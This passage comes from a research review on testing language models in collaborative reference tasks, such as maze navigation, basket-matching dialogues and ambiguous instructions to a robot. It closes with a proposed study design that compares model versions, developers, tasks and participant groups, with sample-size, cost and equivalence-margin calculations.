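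The models' stated probabilities were no better than plain moves for three of the four, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1 mini. Shi and colleagues then used 100 other mazes to learn how to correct the probabilities. After four rounds of messages, the correction had at least doubled every model's success rate. But the mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4 nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right did about as well as the learned correction, so much of that model's improvement may come from the layout of these mazes. GPT-5 gained slightly more from the learned correction than from the crude rule.

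Another remedy, estimating the probabilities from ten separate answers, was tested on two models and helped GPT-4.1 mini but not GPT-5.4 nano. When these two models passed on their full responses, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4 nano could solve more than 85% of complete mazes alone. These results aren't directly comparable to GPT-4.1 mini's score of 0.39 in the earlier study, because Shi and colleagues counted a maze as solved only if every move was correct, while the earlier score gave partial credit.

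Results from tests with recorded dialogues are similarly uneven. For *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 Japanese instructions to a household robot, each with a photo and an earlier conversation. About half were ambiguous. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL 8B found the right object for the ambiguous ones, with and without the earlier conversation.

| Source of the ambiguity | Without the conversation | With it |
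|---|---|---|
| The speaker leaves out the object ("pass") | 24% | 85% |
| A pronoun ("put it on the table") | 21% | 64% |
| Several objects with the same feature | 53% | 67% |
| Several objects of the same kind | 55% | 62% |

The conversation helped most when it supplied a missing word and least when several similar objects were in view, which is the usual situation in a basket task. The model recognised at least 97% of the instructions with a pronoun or a missing object as ambiguous, but only 33% of those that fitted several objects of the same kind. A matcher that misses this kind of ambiguity has no reason to ask which basket the director means.

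Larger models aren't reliably better at tracking what a speaker could mean. *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding* (Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino, October 2026) tested 18 models on photos with recorded dialogues. After each turn, the model had to mark every object the speaker could still mean. Once only one object was possible, the largest Qwen3.5 model found it 82% of the time, compared with 74% for a model about a seventh of its size. But when several objects were possible, the smaller model did better (F1 of 0.49 against 0.44). Two versions of GPT-5.6 did best, at 0.65. The models tended to miss possible objects, and some settled on too few of them early in the dialogue.

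Neither test let the model ask questions, so neither can replace a live session. But they suggest that when a description fits several baskets in a live session, it is worth counting how often the matcher mentions the others before choosing.

### Other people

The live studies also drew on narrow groups, either students at one university or fluent English speakers in a single country. In the basket study, 94% of participants were native English speakers. Japanese speakers, for instance, often leave out words that English requires, so their descriptions may shorten differently and leave the model more to infer.

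Participants' experience with AI could also affect the results. In the basket study, people in human and mixed pairs reported similar familiarity with AI, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups. Beginners and experts might still get different results with a model, but 17 or 22 mixed pairs per role are too few to find out.

People's habits also change. A matcher who gave up asking the AI questions in the basket study might keep asking after a year of using better models. If a new study gets better results, the participants may have changed as well as the model.

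### A design for comparing models

A researcher can separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time.

| Does the result hold for… | Change | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| a new version? | Old and new version of one model | Prompt, reasoning setting, task, source of participants |
| another developer's model? | Models from at least three developers | Task, source of participants, time spent adjusting each prompt |
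| another task? | For example, baskets and then a shelf to assemble | Models and source of participants |
| other people? | For example, students and older adults, or English and Japanese speakers | Models, objects and interface |

The second row is difficult because one prompt may suit some models better than others. A fair approach is to run two conditions. In one, every model gets the same instructions. In the other, the researcher adjusts the prompt for each model, spending equal time on each and using objects that won't appear in the study. If a model does badly only with the shared prompt, the problem is the instructions.

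The study also needs its own human pairs. Human matchers averaged 80% in the first round with one set of baskets and 100% with another, so a baseline from an earlier study could make the same model look excellent or poor. The software should randomly assign people to a human partner or one of the models during the same weeks.

Suppose the researcher tests four models, each as director and as matcher, alongside human pairs, for a total of nine conditions. With 39 pairs in each, the number needed earlier to detect a difference between 80% and 60% success, the study requires 351 pairs and 390 people. Paying each person $12 for an hour's session would cost $4,680, before platform fees and lost pairs. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% would take about 140 pairs per condition, which is probably too many for most teams. A more practical approach is to screen more models with recorded human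 descriptions, then choose a few for live sessions. Including at least one that did badly in the screening would help check whether it predicts results with people.

When a developer releases an update, the researcher can repeat a smaller version of the study with the new model, the old one and some human pairs. All three should be tested together because the people who sign up may have changed since the first study. A company may withdraw the old model, so one of the original models should have open weights, which the researcher can save and run again unchanged. If the saved model does better with people than it did in the first study, and the software is the same, the participants have probably changed.

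Some of the objects should stay unpublished. Zeng and colleagues put their 356 basket dialogues online, which helps other researchers, but later models may have trained on them. A new model that does well on the published baskets and badly on hidden ones has probably learned the test material.

The researcher should also decide beforehand how close the new model's pairs must score to human pairs to count as equal. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that they are equal, because a small study can miss a large gap. If the margin is 5 percentage points and the new model's pairs score 3 points below human pairs, with a confidence interval from 12 below to 6 above, the result is inconclusive. The model has matched human partners only if the whole interval lies within the margin.
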